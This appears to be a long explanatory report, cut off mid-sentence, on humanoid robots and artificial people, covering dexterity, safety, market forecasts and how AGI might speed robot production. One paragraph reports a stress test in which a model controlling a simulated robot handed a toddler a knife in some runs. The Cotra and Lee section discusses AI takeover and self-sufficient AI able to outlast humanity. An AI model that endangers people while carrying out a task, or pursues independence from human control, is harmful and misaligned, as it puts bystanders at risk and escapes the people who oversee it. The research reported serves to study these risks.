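In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, yet couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this paradox to evolution. Animals have been getting better at perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard because people aren't very good at it.

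The dishwasher results fit this well, and so does a test on the simulated platform RoboColiseum. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

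AI researchers didn't expect Moravec's paradox to hold. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they thought machines would fold laundry long before solving a famous problem in mathematics. AI solved such a problem in 2026, while the robots Epoch AI assessed still failed on about a quarter of the harder garments. But the paradox is only an observation and may not always hold. Walking was once among the hardest problems in robotics, and Biswas says most modern humanoids learn it in simulation.

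### Too little data

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable stock of recorded robot movements existed. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), one of Meta's language models was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets have at most about a million episodes, each a record of everything a robot saw and did during one task. An episode holds far more data than a token, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. But if an average episode lasts 20 seconds (an assumed figure), a million episodes come to about 5,600 hours, less than an adult spends awake in a year.

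Much of this data comes from people operating robots by remote control, and each hour of data takes roughly an hour of human work. A company like 1X therefore has a second reason to employ operators, since their work in customers' homes could also provide training data for the robot.

Robot developers have several ways to get more from limited training data, including sharing it between robots. Google DeepMind (2025) found that skills taught only to ALOHA 2, a research robot with two arms, also worked on the Apollo humanoid. Training on many tasks seems to help too. Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with specialist models across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, and the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

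Simulation is much cheaper, and it has worked very well for walking but less well for hands. A foot's contact with the floor is fairly simple, whereas a damp sock folds, stretches and sticks to other socks, and small errors in the simulated physics add up. The Stanford review concludes that simulations still need a lot of real data to stay accurate. Hands also need more precision. Epoch AI notes that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass.

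The language model GPT-6.2 Astra learned to fit parts on a conveyor after five practice runs, so some of its other training must carry over to robots. Playground suspects that the leading laboratories now also train their models specifically for robot control. If general knowledge can supply the planning, the shortage of robot data may mainly be a shortage of data about physical contact, which is where the models failed with the dishwasher and the washing machine.

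### Touch and dexterity

Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that humanoids won't become dexterous by watching videos of people, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. In an experiment he described, a woman took about four times as long to light a match after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, though she could still see and move normally. He also argued that AI learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and process them, and that nobody has done this for touch.

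Companies that train on video and simulation are betting that cameras and a broadly trained model can make up for most of this, and they have some evidence. Physical Intelligence's robot put a key in a lock and turned it, apparently without force sensors. But it took about five times as long as a person, and the company's success rate across a set of similarly difficult tasks averaged about 52%. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, though these robots repeat one job in one factory.

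DeepMind's own results from July 2026 also support Brooks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the Apollo robot, using multi-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in during only 36%. Unlike removing a bulb, screwing one in requires lining up the threads, which people do largely by feel. The same hands tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, while a different robot with simple grippers succeeded at general picking and placing 74% of the time.

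Some companies are adding touch sensors to their robots. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes new hands for NEO that sense contact and control their force. The sensors don't solve the data problem, because old recordings contain no touch data and a company that adds touch has to start collecting again.

### Safety near people

Amazon keeps people out of the area where Vulcan works, but a home robot has to share its space with people, possibly including toddlers.

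Falling is the most basic danger. When something goes wrong with a factory arm, cutting the power usually makes it safe, but a robot on two legs may fall over if its motors stop. According to the maker's figures in Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and stands 1.68 metres tall. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall, the energy is

$$E = mgh = 30 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 235 \text{ joules}$$

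which is the same as a one-kilogram weight dropped from 24 metres. NEO's soft body would spread the blow, and 30 kilograms is light for a robot of that height. A heavier machine would be more useful for lifting people and more dangerous to stand next to. Brooks says there is still no demonstration that works repeatedly of a robot helping an old person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet.

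A robot also has to understand its surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, both as written descriptions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a real kitchen. The results do show that a model's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave when controlling a robot.

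### Battery life

NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours and lasts about four hours, according to its maker, so the robot uses an average of about 210 watts for movement, sensors and computing. To run for a 16-hour day without recharging, it would need four times the capacity. Ordinary lithium-ion cells store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the larger battery would add roughly 10 kilograms to the 30-kilogram robot, which would need more power to carry the weight.

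Having to recharge is at most a nuisance for chores, because a robot can do it between jobs. It would be a bigger problem for an artificial person, who would have to leave for the charger several times a day. Running the mind on board would use even more power. The mind could run in a data centre instead, but then the robot would depend on its network connection.

### Faces, skin and movement

A robot could do every chore perfectly and still obviously be a machine, and one that looks nearly human may bother people more than one that looks like a robot. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, but grow uneasy when the resemblance is almost complete. He called this drop in affection the uncanny valley and thought that movement would deepen it. One of his examples was an artificial hand that looks real until someone shakes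 it and finds it limp and cold.

Mori proposed his idea without data, and later experiments have given it mixed support. The unease seems most consistent when features don't match, such as lifelike skin around lifeless eyes. Improving one part of a robot can therefore make the whole more unsettling, since a better face can make a stiff neck more noticeable.

Recent humanoid robots have resembled people convincingly in one respect at a time. In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng showed a humanoid called IRON that walked so naturally that many viewers suspected a person was inside. The company had its covering cut open on stage to show the machinery. IRON had no human face. In January 2025, the American company Realbotix showed Aria, a $175,000 robot with a silicone face, which couldn't walk and moved on a wheeled base.

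Speech is hard to imitate because people watch each other's lips. In January 2026, engineers at Columbia University presented a soft-skinned robot face with 26 motors that had learned to move its lips in time with speech. It first learned what its motors did by practising in front of a mirror, then learned from videos of people talking and singing. It still had trouble with sounds like "b", which needs the lips to close completely, and "w", which needs them to pucker.

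Makers of household robots have little reason to make them closely resemble people. 1X gives NEO a washable cover in tan, grey or dark brown instead of imitation skin, which is cheaper and avoids the uncanny valley. Even if household robots improve rapidly, the only developers of a human likeness could therefore be a few companies and laboratories that want it for its own sake.

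## When are humanoid helpers and companions expected in homes?

A humanoid robot for the home is already on sale, but forecasts of when people will live with one range from the next few years to after 2050. Forecasters often conflate three events: a company sells a humanoid for home use, a robot does most chores in ordinary households without help, and people accept a robot as a companion or even a partner. Most engineers polled in 2026 expected household robots to become a normal part of life in the 2030s or later, and many thought a general-purpose humanoid would be among the hardest to build. The best-known forecast of love and marriage with robots, made in 2007, is for about 2050.

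### Robots on sale

1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO on 28 October 2025. According to It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, this was the first time anyone could order a humanoid designed for general help. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* (2026) quotes 1X calling NEO "consumer-ready", although the robot still relied on remote operators.

Other makers plan to follow. Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot* says Figure's chief executive planned to test a few robots in homes during 2026. His goal was a robot that could do useful work in an unfamiliar home for days with very little human help, but he gave no date for selling it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* that Elon Musk aims to sell Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, to the public by the end of 2027. Musk has warned, however, that the rollout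 will be "agonizingly slow".

A sale date is weak evidence of what a robot can do, because a company can start selling whenever it likes and may have a good reason to sell early. Sacra's investor research report *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* concludes that the first home robots are less about selling in volume than about collecting training data from many different homes. The company Sunday has handed out more than 1,000 gloves that record how people do their chores. Collecting such data works as a plan only if more data makes robots much better. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday found that some engineers expected robots to improve with data as language models had, while others were very sceptical.

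"On sale" can also be confused with "common". Money.pl's *Humanoidalne roboty wejdą do domów w USA* (2026) predicts that household humanoids will enter the American market in 5 to 15 years. Americans can already order one, so the forecast makes sense only if it means that many people will buy them.

### How much housework could AI do?

The most careful expert study of automating chores is now several years old. For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues invited 285 AI experts in Britain and Japan to take part, and 65 agreed. Between September 2020 and June 2021, the experts estimated how much of the time people spend on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated within five and ten years. The researchers sought similar numbers of men and women, and of people from universities, business, and corporate research and start-ups.

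The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts first answer separately, then see a summary of the group's answers and may change their own. Those who gave the highest and lowest estimates also explained their reasons in writing. After reading these, 57 of the 65 experts changed some answers, and the typical spread on a task (its standard deviation) fell from 28 percentage points to 24. On average, the experts thought AI could take over 27% of the time spent on a task within five years and 39% within ten.

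| Task or group of experts | Average share of time automatable within ten years |
|---|---|
| All 17 tasks | 39% |
| Grocery shopping (the highest) | 59% |
| Housework | 44% |
| Care work | 28% |
| Physical childcare (the lowest) | 21% |
| British experts | 42% |
| Japanese experts | 36% |
| Experts in business | 42% |
| Experts in universities | 40% |
| Experts in corporate research and start-ups | 35% |

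For the 39%, the experts had to count time saved by any use of AI, not just robots, so an app that reorders milk would count as saving shopping time. The figure is also an average that gives every task equal weight, however many hours it takes. If AI halved the time for a ten-minute job and did nothing for a two-hour one, the average would be 25%, but the household would save only 4% of the time it spends on the two jobs. Even the 44% for housework would leave people doing more than half of it.

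Forecasts varied far more between individual experts than between groups of experts. The most pessimistic expert thought AI could take over 9% of the time spent on an average task within ten years, and the most optimistic thought 72%. British men were more optimistic than British women, but in Japan the women were more optimistic. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert jobs have done little housework and so see little demand for expensive machines to do it. In a 2016 survey, only 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any domestic work. One Japanese woman on the panel argued that there is demand, because people already pay high prices for good vacuum cleaners and rice cookers.

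The experts in corporate research and start-ups, who probably work most closely on building such products, gave the lowest estimates. That is a reason for some caution about the higher estimates from the other groups. But the groups were small and were not randomly selected, so the gap of five to seven points may not hold for AI experts in general.

Many panellists also struggled to separate what machines could do from what people would allow. They were asked to judge only technical feasibility, but most of their written objections to automating care were about privacy, child development or social acceptance. One called automating care the very last thing society would accept. The low figure for childcare therefore partly reflects how they expected parents to feel about it, and a breakthrough in robot hands might not raise it much.

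### What roboticists expected in 2026

*Універсальні гуманоїдні роботи з’являться в домівках не раніше ніж за 5–10 років* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, reports a more recent poll of 61 members of the robotics team at SoftServe, a technology company. Of these, 44% thought robots would become a normal part of life in ordinary households in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036, and 41% thought it would take longer.

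The news report combines these groups to say that 85% expect it to take at least 5 to 10 years, which makes the engineers sound more pessimistic than they are. If the other 15% expected it sooner, 59% expected it by 2036. The median answer would then be about nine years, assuming answers within the five-to-ten-year group are evenly spread.

But "robots" could include vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which are arguably a normal part of life already. Companies sold nearly 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The engineers rated general-purpose humanoids among the hardest robots to build, along with machines that learn a new physical job from a spoken instruction and systems that fully replace skilled workers such as electricians. They would presumably give a later date for a humanoid that does most chores than for household robots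 in general.

Sixty-one employees of the same company had to pick the next device to become as common as the robot vacuum cleaner. Of the 61, 27% chose a gardening robot, 20% a companion to help care for older people and 11% a robot that irons. Their answers don't represent the whole industry.

Participants in the November discussion on AIhub gave no dates, and they disagreed about whether home robots should look like people. Joydeep Biswas gave the usual argument for the human shape, which is that homes and tools suit human bodies, so a humanoid could take a person's place without changes to the house. He added that this assumes humanoids that work properly, which don't yet exist. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested that several specialised robots working together might match a person's abilities instead. If she is right, machines could do most household chores without humanoids.

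Researchers are moving towards humanoid robots anyway. Biswas said that 55 humanoid teams had entered this year's RoboCup, an international robot football competition, and that its football leagues will admit only humanoids from 2028.

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), a late-November briefing, is more optimistic. Its headline continues "sooner than you think", and it suggests that humanoids may go to homes first. The magazine also sees serious obstacles, according to a summary by the Russian news site Life.ru (2026). About 60% of humanoids are used for data collection, research or entertainment, and ordinary work needs parts that last longer. Reflex Robotics, for example, wants its robots' joints to survive 20 million bends. A joint that bends once every two seconds for eight hours a day would reach that total in under four years.

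### The makers' promises

Robot makers and their suppliers give much earlier dates. In August 2026 the chief executive of Neura Robotics, a German company, predicted that robots would take over every physical task within two to five years, as Tom's Guide reports in *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. He said there would be "no exceptions", which would include the electrical work that SoftServe's engineers considered very hard to automate. Doing every physical task is more demanding than helping in a home, and he expects robots to do it by 2031 at the latest.

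Scientific American contrasts two other forecasts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2025 that humanoids were "a few-years-away problem". Six months later Rodney Brooks wrote that even the first profitable use of humanoids was more than ten years off. He has also called Musk's vision of humanoids in the home "pure fantasy thinking" and predicts that successful robots will have wheels and won't look human. Nvidia sells computers for robots, so it gains if companies start building humanoids now. Brooks has an opposing interest because he has his own robot company.

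Humanoid makers need money long before they have a finished product. Investment in humanoids rose from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025, according to Lichtenberg, but a company that told investors to expect nothing useful until 2040 would struggle to raise money. An early date also attracts customers and engineers. Makers therefore have a reason to publish their most hopeful estimate, though this doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong.

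### The banks' projections

Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030. It expects 3 billion to be in use by 2060, with 62% of them, or nearly 1.9 billion, in homes. Investment banks can earn fees when companies in a growing industry raise money or sell shares, so they benefit from interest in humanoids even if a projection for 2060 is badly wrong.

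The projection to 2030 requires annual growth of

$$\left(\frac{1{,}200{,}000}{90{,}000}\right)^{1/4} - 1 \approx 91\%$$

for four years (the article gives 86%, which doesn't quite fit its own figures). Growth that fast is possible for a new product. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global that companies shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

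Even so, 90,000 for all of 2026 looks high. If shipments in each of the first two quarters were no higher than in the third, companies would have to ship at least 40,500 in the last quarter, about two and a half times the third-quarter figure. The bank and the research firm may count different machines as humanoids, which would explain some of the difference.

To get from 1.2 million a year in 2030 to 3 billion in use by 2060, shipments would have to keep growing by a rate $g$ that satisfies

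$$1.2 \text{ million} \times \sum_{k=0}^{30}(1+g)^k = 3 \text{ billion}$$

This gives about 23% a year for thirty years, even if no robot ever wore out. If each robot lasted ten years, factories would have to make 300 million a year just to replace old ones, about three times the world's current annual production of motor vehicles. If the joints lasted only four years and couldn't be replaced, factories would have to make 750 million a year.

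The bank's projection assumes that humanoids will get much cheaper, with the cost of parts for a Chinese model falling from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030. It also assumes that ageing populations, labour shortages and rising wages will make employers want them. Population trends are fairly easy to predict, but they show only how many workers will be missing, and the projection also depends on robots being able to do the work. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, says the technology's importance depends on lower costs and better dexterity, neither of which is guaranteed by a shortage of workers.

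The labour argument is also weaker for homes than for factories. A warehouse that can't find staff may buy a robot because it would otherwise lose business. Most housework is unpaid, so a family that can't afford a robot carries on doing its own washing. A family will buy one only if the free time is worth the price, or if someone needs care that the family can't provide. Yet nearly two thirds of the 3 billion robots are supposed to be in homes.

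In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected about a billion humanoids by 2050, roughly 90% of them in industry and commerce. That leaves about 100 million for everything else, including homes, compared with Bank of America's 1.9 billion for 2060. Ten years of fast growth could account for part of the difference, but the banks plainly disagree about who will want a humanoid.

They do agree that industry comes first. Bank of America cites research forecasting that 72% of humanoid installations in 2027 will be in warehouses, car plants and other factories, and Lichtenberg calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story". The Economist, by contrast, suggests that humanoids may go into homes first.

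### Sales and human likeness

A sales forecast includes any machine with a roughly human shape, whatever its face or behavior. Bank of America's analysts stress that humanoids will be worth buying before they fully match human ability. The projection of 3 billion could therefore be correct even if all of them were obviously machines, with cloth covers and cameras for eyes.

A sales forecast could also fail completely even if an artificial person existed. If a laboratory spent $50 million building one robot that nobody could tell from a human being, that would settle the Metaculus question about indistinguishable humanoids but add only one unit to sales. Sales depend on price and usefulness, and a convincing likeness might reduce sales by making the robot more expensive or more unsettling.

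A robot companion may not need to look perfectly human, and even makers who want a human look may not aim for perfection. The American roboticist David Hanson built Sophia, a talking robot with a realistic face. The New Yorker's *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human* (2026) compares Sophia to a marionette worked by software and sensors, and identifies Hanson's real innovation as a robot "just real enough to be appealing and relatable".

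### Love and marriage by 2050

David Levy, a British chess master and writer on AI, made the best-known forecast about robot partners in his 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots*. He predicted that by about 2050 love with robots would be as normal as love with other people. In interviews he said that people would also be marrying robots by then, and that Massachusetts would probably be the first place to allow it.

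Levy started from psychologists' findings that two people are more likely to fall in love if they are similar, spend a lot of time together and each feel that the other likes them. He argued that engineers could design a robot to meet all these conditions. He also pointed out that people already grow attached to pets and even to electronic toys, and that ideas about who may marry whom had changed greatly within a lifetime. He thought that if a robot consistently behaved as though it had feelings, including love, people would have no good reason to deny that those feelings were real.

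Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, rejected this last step in *Alone Together* (2011). She argued that a machine that performs affection feels none, and that people who get used to it may come to expect less from each other. The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who launched a campaign against sex robots in 2015, objected that such relationships copy prostitution, in which the buyer can ignore the other person's wishes and feelings. These are mainly arguments that love with robots would be bad. They don't show that it won't happen, because people may well choose it anyway.

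The forecast also combines love, marriage and human likeness, though each could arrive without the others. In 2018 Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man, held a wedding with Hatsune Miku, a cartoon singer who appeared in his home as a small hologram. She looked nothing like a real woman, and the ceremony had no legal force. In 2020 the company behind the device ended the service that let her talk to him. His case shows that, at least for some people, affection can come decades before a lifelike body, as it has for many users of AI companions.

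Legal marriage to robots could come much later than affection for them. Both partners have to be able to consent, and no country recognises a robot as a person who can. A legislature would have to change that, so the 2050 forecast depends partly on politics. "Normal" is also vague. It might mean that most people know somebody with a robot partner or that nobody minds, and these could happen decades apart.

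### Do people want them?

Most people don't seem to want a humanoid yet. *People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises a Forbes survey in which 78% of respondents were "detractors", who saw humanoids as more threatening than helpful. Their main worries were safety and jobs. Men were more favourable than women, younger people more than older ones, and Britons slightly more than Americans. The median respondent still expected humanoids to be common in everyday life within ten years, which is close to the middle answer SoftServe's engineers gave for household robots.

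Of the few respondents who had met a humanoid, 88% described the experience as positive, and their interest in buying one was three times as high as that of respondents who hadn't. Koetsier takes this as evidence that meeting a robot changes people's minds. It may, but people who like robots are also more likely to seek one out, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Older surveys found particular resistance to robot caregivers. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 70% of people in the European Union had a positive view of robots, yet 60% thought robots should be banned from caring for children, older people and disabled people. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of Americans said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member. Both surveys predate capable chatbots, and attitudes may have softened since.

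The Forbes survey gives little idea of how many people would want a robot as a companion or partner, since someone willing to let a humanoid clean the bathroom might not want its company. Meeting one for a few minutes at a demonstration also isn't much of a guide to whether a person would want it around every evening.

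## Would AGI soon make artificial people possible?

AGI would probably speed up work on artificial people a great deal, but estimates of the lag between the two run from about a year to more than twenty. Much of this spread arises because forecasters measure the lag between different events. Metaculus users have forecast dates for both general AI and a robot that passes for human, while others have mainly considered robot workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) argues that robots would multiply soon after AI could do people's mental work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could survive without people. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project offered a guess in an online discussion, *how quickly could robots scale up*.

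| Forecaster | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Factories make a billion humanoids a year | About a year |
| Cotra | AI can do all the work of producing AI | The AI industry uses it widely | A couple of years at most |
| Binder | AGI | Robot production reaches tens of millions | A few years |
| Lee | AI could run a society by directing human workers | Robots do everything people can, at a reasonable cost | Ten years or more |
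| Metaculus users, autumn 2025 | General AI | The public can't tell a humanoid from a person | About 23 years |

Only the Metaculus forecast requires a human look.

### What AGI could speed up

A rough way to estimate the lag is to split the remaining work into thinking, which AGI could speed up, and waiting for things to happen in the physical world, which it mostly couldn't. If the thinking would take people $W$ years, AGI does it $s$ times as fast, and the waiting takes $P$ years, the lag is

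$$L = \frac{W}{s} + P$$

Suppose $W$ is 15 years and $P$ is 5 (both figures are invented). People alone would need 20 years. AGI that thinks ten times as fast would cut that to six and a half, but even AGI that thinks a thousand times as fast would need just over five. So whether AGI would soon make artificial people possible depends mostly on $P$.

Binder thinks the physical part of the problem is small. An AI that can do every remote job can do mechanical engineering and animation, which require skill at spatial reasoning and at predicting how objects move, so Binder concludes that it could also operate a robot. Suitable machines already exist. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. On this view, a competent controller can do skilled work with a crude body,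 as amputees do when they farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

An example from housework provides some support. One commenter in *how quickly could robots scale up* points to a robot that students built from about $30,000 of parts. With a person controlling it, the robot vacuumed, made coffee, emptied a dishwasher and did the laundry. An AI that could control the robot as well as that person did could do the same chores.

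But an AGI might not steer a robot that well at first. An animator can spend an hour on one second of film, whereas a robot has a fraction of a second to react when a wet glass starts to slip. The AGI would have to learn to react that quickly, and recorded touch data is scarce. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra expects this scarcity to matter less than it does now, because she thinks AIs produced by automated AI research would need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill, including how to operate robots. After that, the main jobs would be to deploy the AI in enough places and to make enough actuators, the parts that move a machine.

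AGI could also write better simulations for robots to practise in, though somebody would first have to measure how real skin and cloth behave. It couldn't shorten some tests. Engineers can speed up a test of how long a knee joint lasts by bending it day and night, but testing whether a robot can live among people for six months without anyone realising it is a robot takes six months. If a team tested one design at a time and succeeded on the fourth, these tests would take two years, however quickly its AI made the changes.

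### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could keep growing even if every human died. Such a population would need robots to run the mines, chip factories and power plants it depends on. Cotra proposed this milestone in January 2026 because people interpret "AGI" so differently. It also matters to her work on whether AI could take over the world, since AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running.

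Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

They agree about more than these dates suggest, and most of their disagreement is about robot bodies. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, and both think the humanoids on sale now aren't very useful. Both also think an AI could run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, long before robots could replace those people. Lee also accepts that output and cost become fairly predictable once a good robot is in production.

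Cotra suspects that control software holds humanoid robots back more than hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, a sufficiently capable AI would have thousands of usable bodies from the start. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, particularly the hands. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, raised Brooks's argument about touch and the reply that robots may not need to copy the human sense. Self-driving cars make up for their cameras' weaknesses with radar and lasers, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

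Lee worries even more about wear and repair. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would have to keep going back to the factory. He is cautious partly because an earlier forecast of his was wrong. About six years ago he watched Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked and needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that the company needed time to make them more reliable and that the profits were thin.

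They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI to do much of that work because it is so profitable, and that a more general AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

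This affects how many people the AIs would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take millions of people or more, because the last 1% of the work is scattered around the world and people would have to be on site to do it, for example for one awkward job at a mine in Chile.

Cotra relies partly on robots, but she also thinks very intelligent AI might skip them and invent tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. She can't put a low upper limit on the probability of that. Lee doubts that AI would discover such a new technology quickly.

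Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would expect to see in the next two or three years. Cotra would move her dates for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She wants to track the quality of robot hands, how many humanoids are made and how many people AI production still needs. She would count any automation that took over more of that production as progress. Lee is watching humanoids in particular, because he thinks companies will use specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and keep a person for the rest. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he is wrong, even if they weren't very good. He would also move his date earlier if they became much cheaper and easier to repair.

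Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives lower estimates from two research firms, 19,100 and just over 22,000, while 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. The highest figure is about twice the lowest, but at this rate of growth that is only about six months' difference. The increase is probably some evidence against Lee's view, although shipment counts don't measure usefulness or repairs.

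Self-sufficient AI and an artificial person are very different goals. One needs millions of robots and no human faces, while the other needs a single robot with a human face. Still, Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a human being's physical abilities to hundreds of millions of robots. Subtracting that from his 50-year median puts the prototype between about 2056 and 2066, which is close to the Metaculus median of 2056 for a robot that passes for human. (Subtracting from a median like this is only a rough guide.)

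Cotra's short lag is harder to apply to artificial people. She expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay the AI industry by a couple of years at most, because it is lightly regulated, doesn't deal mainly with consumers and likes new technology. A company that wanted to put artificial people in family homes would have at most the last of these advantages.

### How fast could factories make robots?

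In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited. Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary human managers and workers would build the robots, without help from other robots or superintelligent AI. Their figures are therefore deliberately cautious about what AGI could do.

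They began with earlier surges in demand. In this table, a growth figure of 2 means that output doubled each year.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Growth after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
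| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière consider a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 the most relevant to robots. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. The researchers doubt that pace will last, because output started from almost nothing and few buyers needed the robots to do useful work. They assume that growth slows until the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year, and that demand then surges. Three years of growth at the accelerated rates would bring output to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

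They then checked this against what factories need. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. That is a small workforce for such an industry, so labour is unlikely to limit production.

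The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The design that Denain and Rivière used needs six of one type, the planetary reducer, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}$$

That is about 30 times 2025's output, and it assumes nobody else gets any. Suppliers could expand, since reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do. Most other parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful.

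Allowing for limits on both factories and reducers, the researchers think output of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simple designs without very dexterous hands. Bank of America expects output close to the lowest of these figures in 2030, without a sudden leap in ability. The robots that factories could make fastest would be the least like people, because dexterous hands need more reducers. Tesla's latest Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers.

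Others have guessed at much faster growth. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, calculated in January 2025 that the world's car factories process enough material for about a billion robots a year, and thought companies might convert them in under five years. Kokotajlo guessed about the same for an all-out effort without superintelligence. That would mean tenfold growth every year for five years, and even synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, grew less than fivefold. One reader objected that robots are precision machines, more like surgical robots than cars, and that moving them from the laboratory to the factory would take 20 years. The data on parts suggests that 20 years is too pessimistic for simple humanoids, though it may be about right for very dexterous ones.

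Maintenance would add to the cost. One commenter calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would need about 22 times as much upkeep as an ordinary one, which might cost 2.2 times the car's price every year. Even at that rate, a $10,000 robot that lasted three years would cost about $3 an hour to own and repair, much less than a worker's wages in a rich country. But people or other robots would have to do the repairs.

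Binder used a different method to forecast tens of millions of robots within a few years, based on American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work, including making more machines, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. If people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of people. The calculation assumes that AGI can do the physical work, and Lee's doubts about hands and worn-out elbows apply to that assumption.

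### A billion robots or one convincing one

Suppose there are a million humanoids and the number doubles every year. The time needed to reach a billion is

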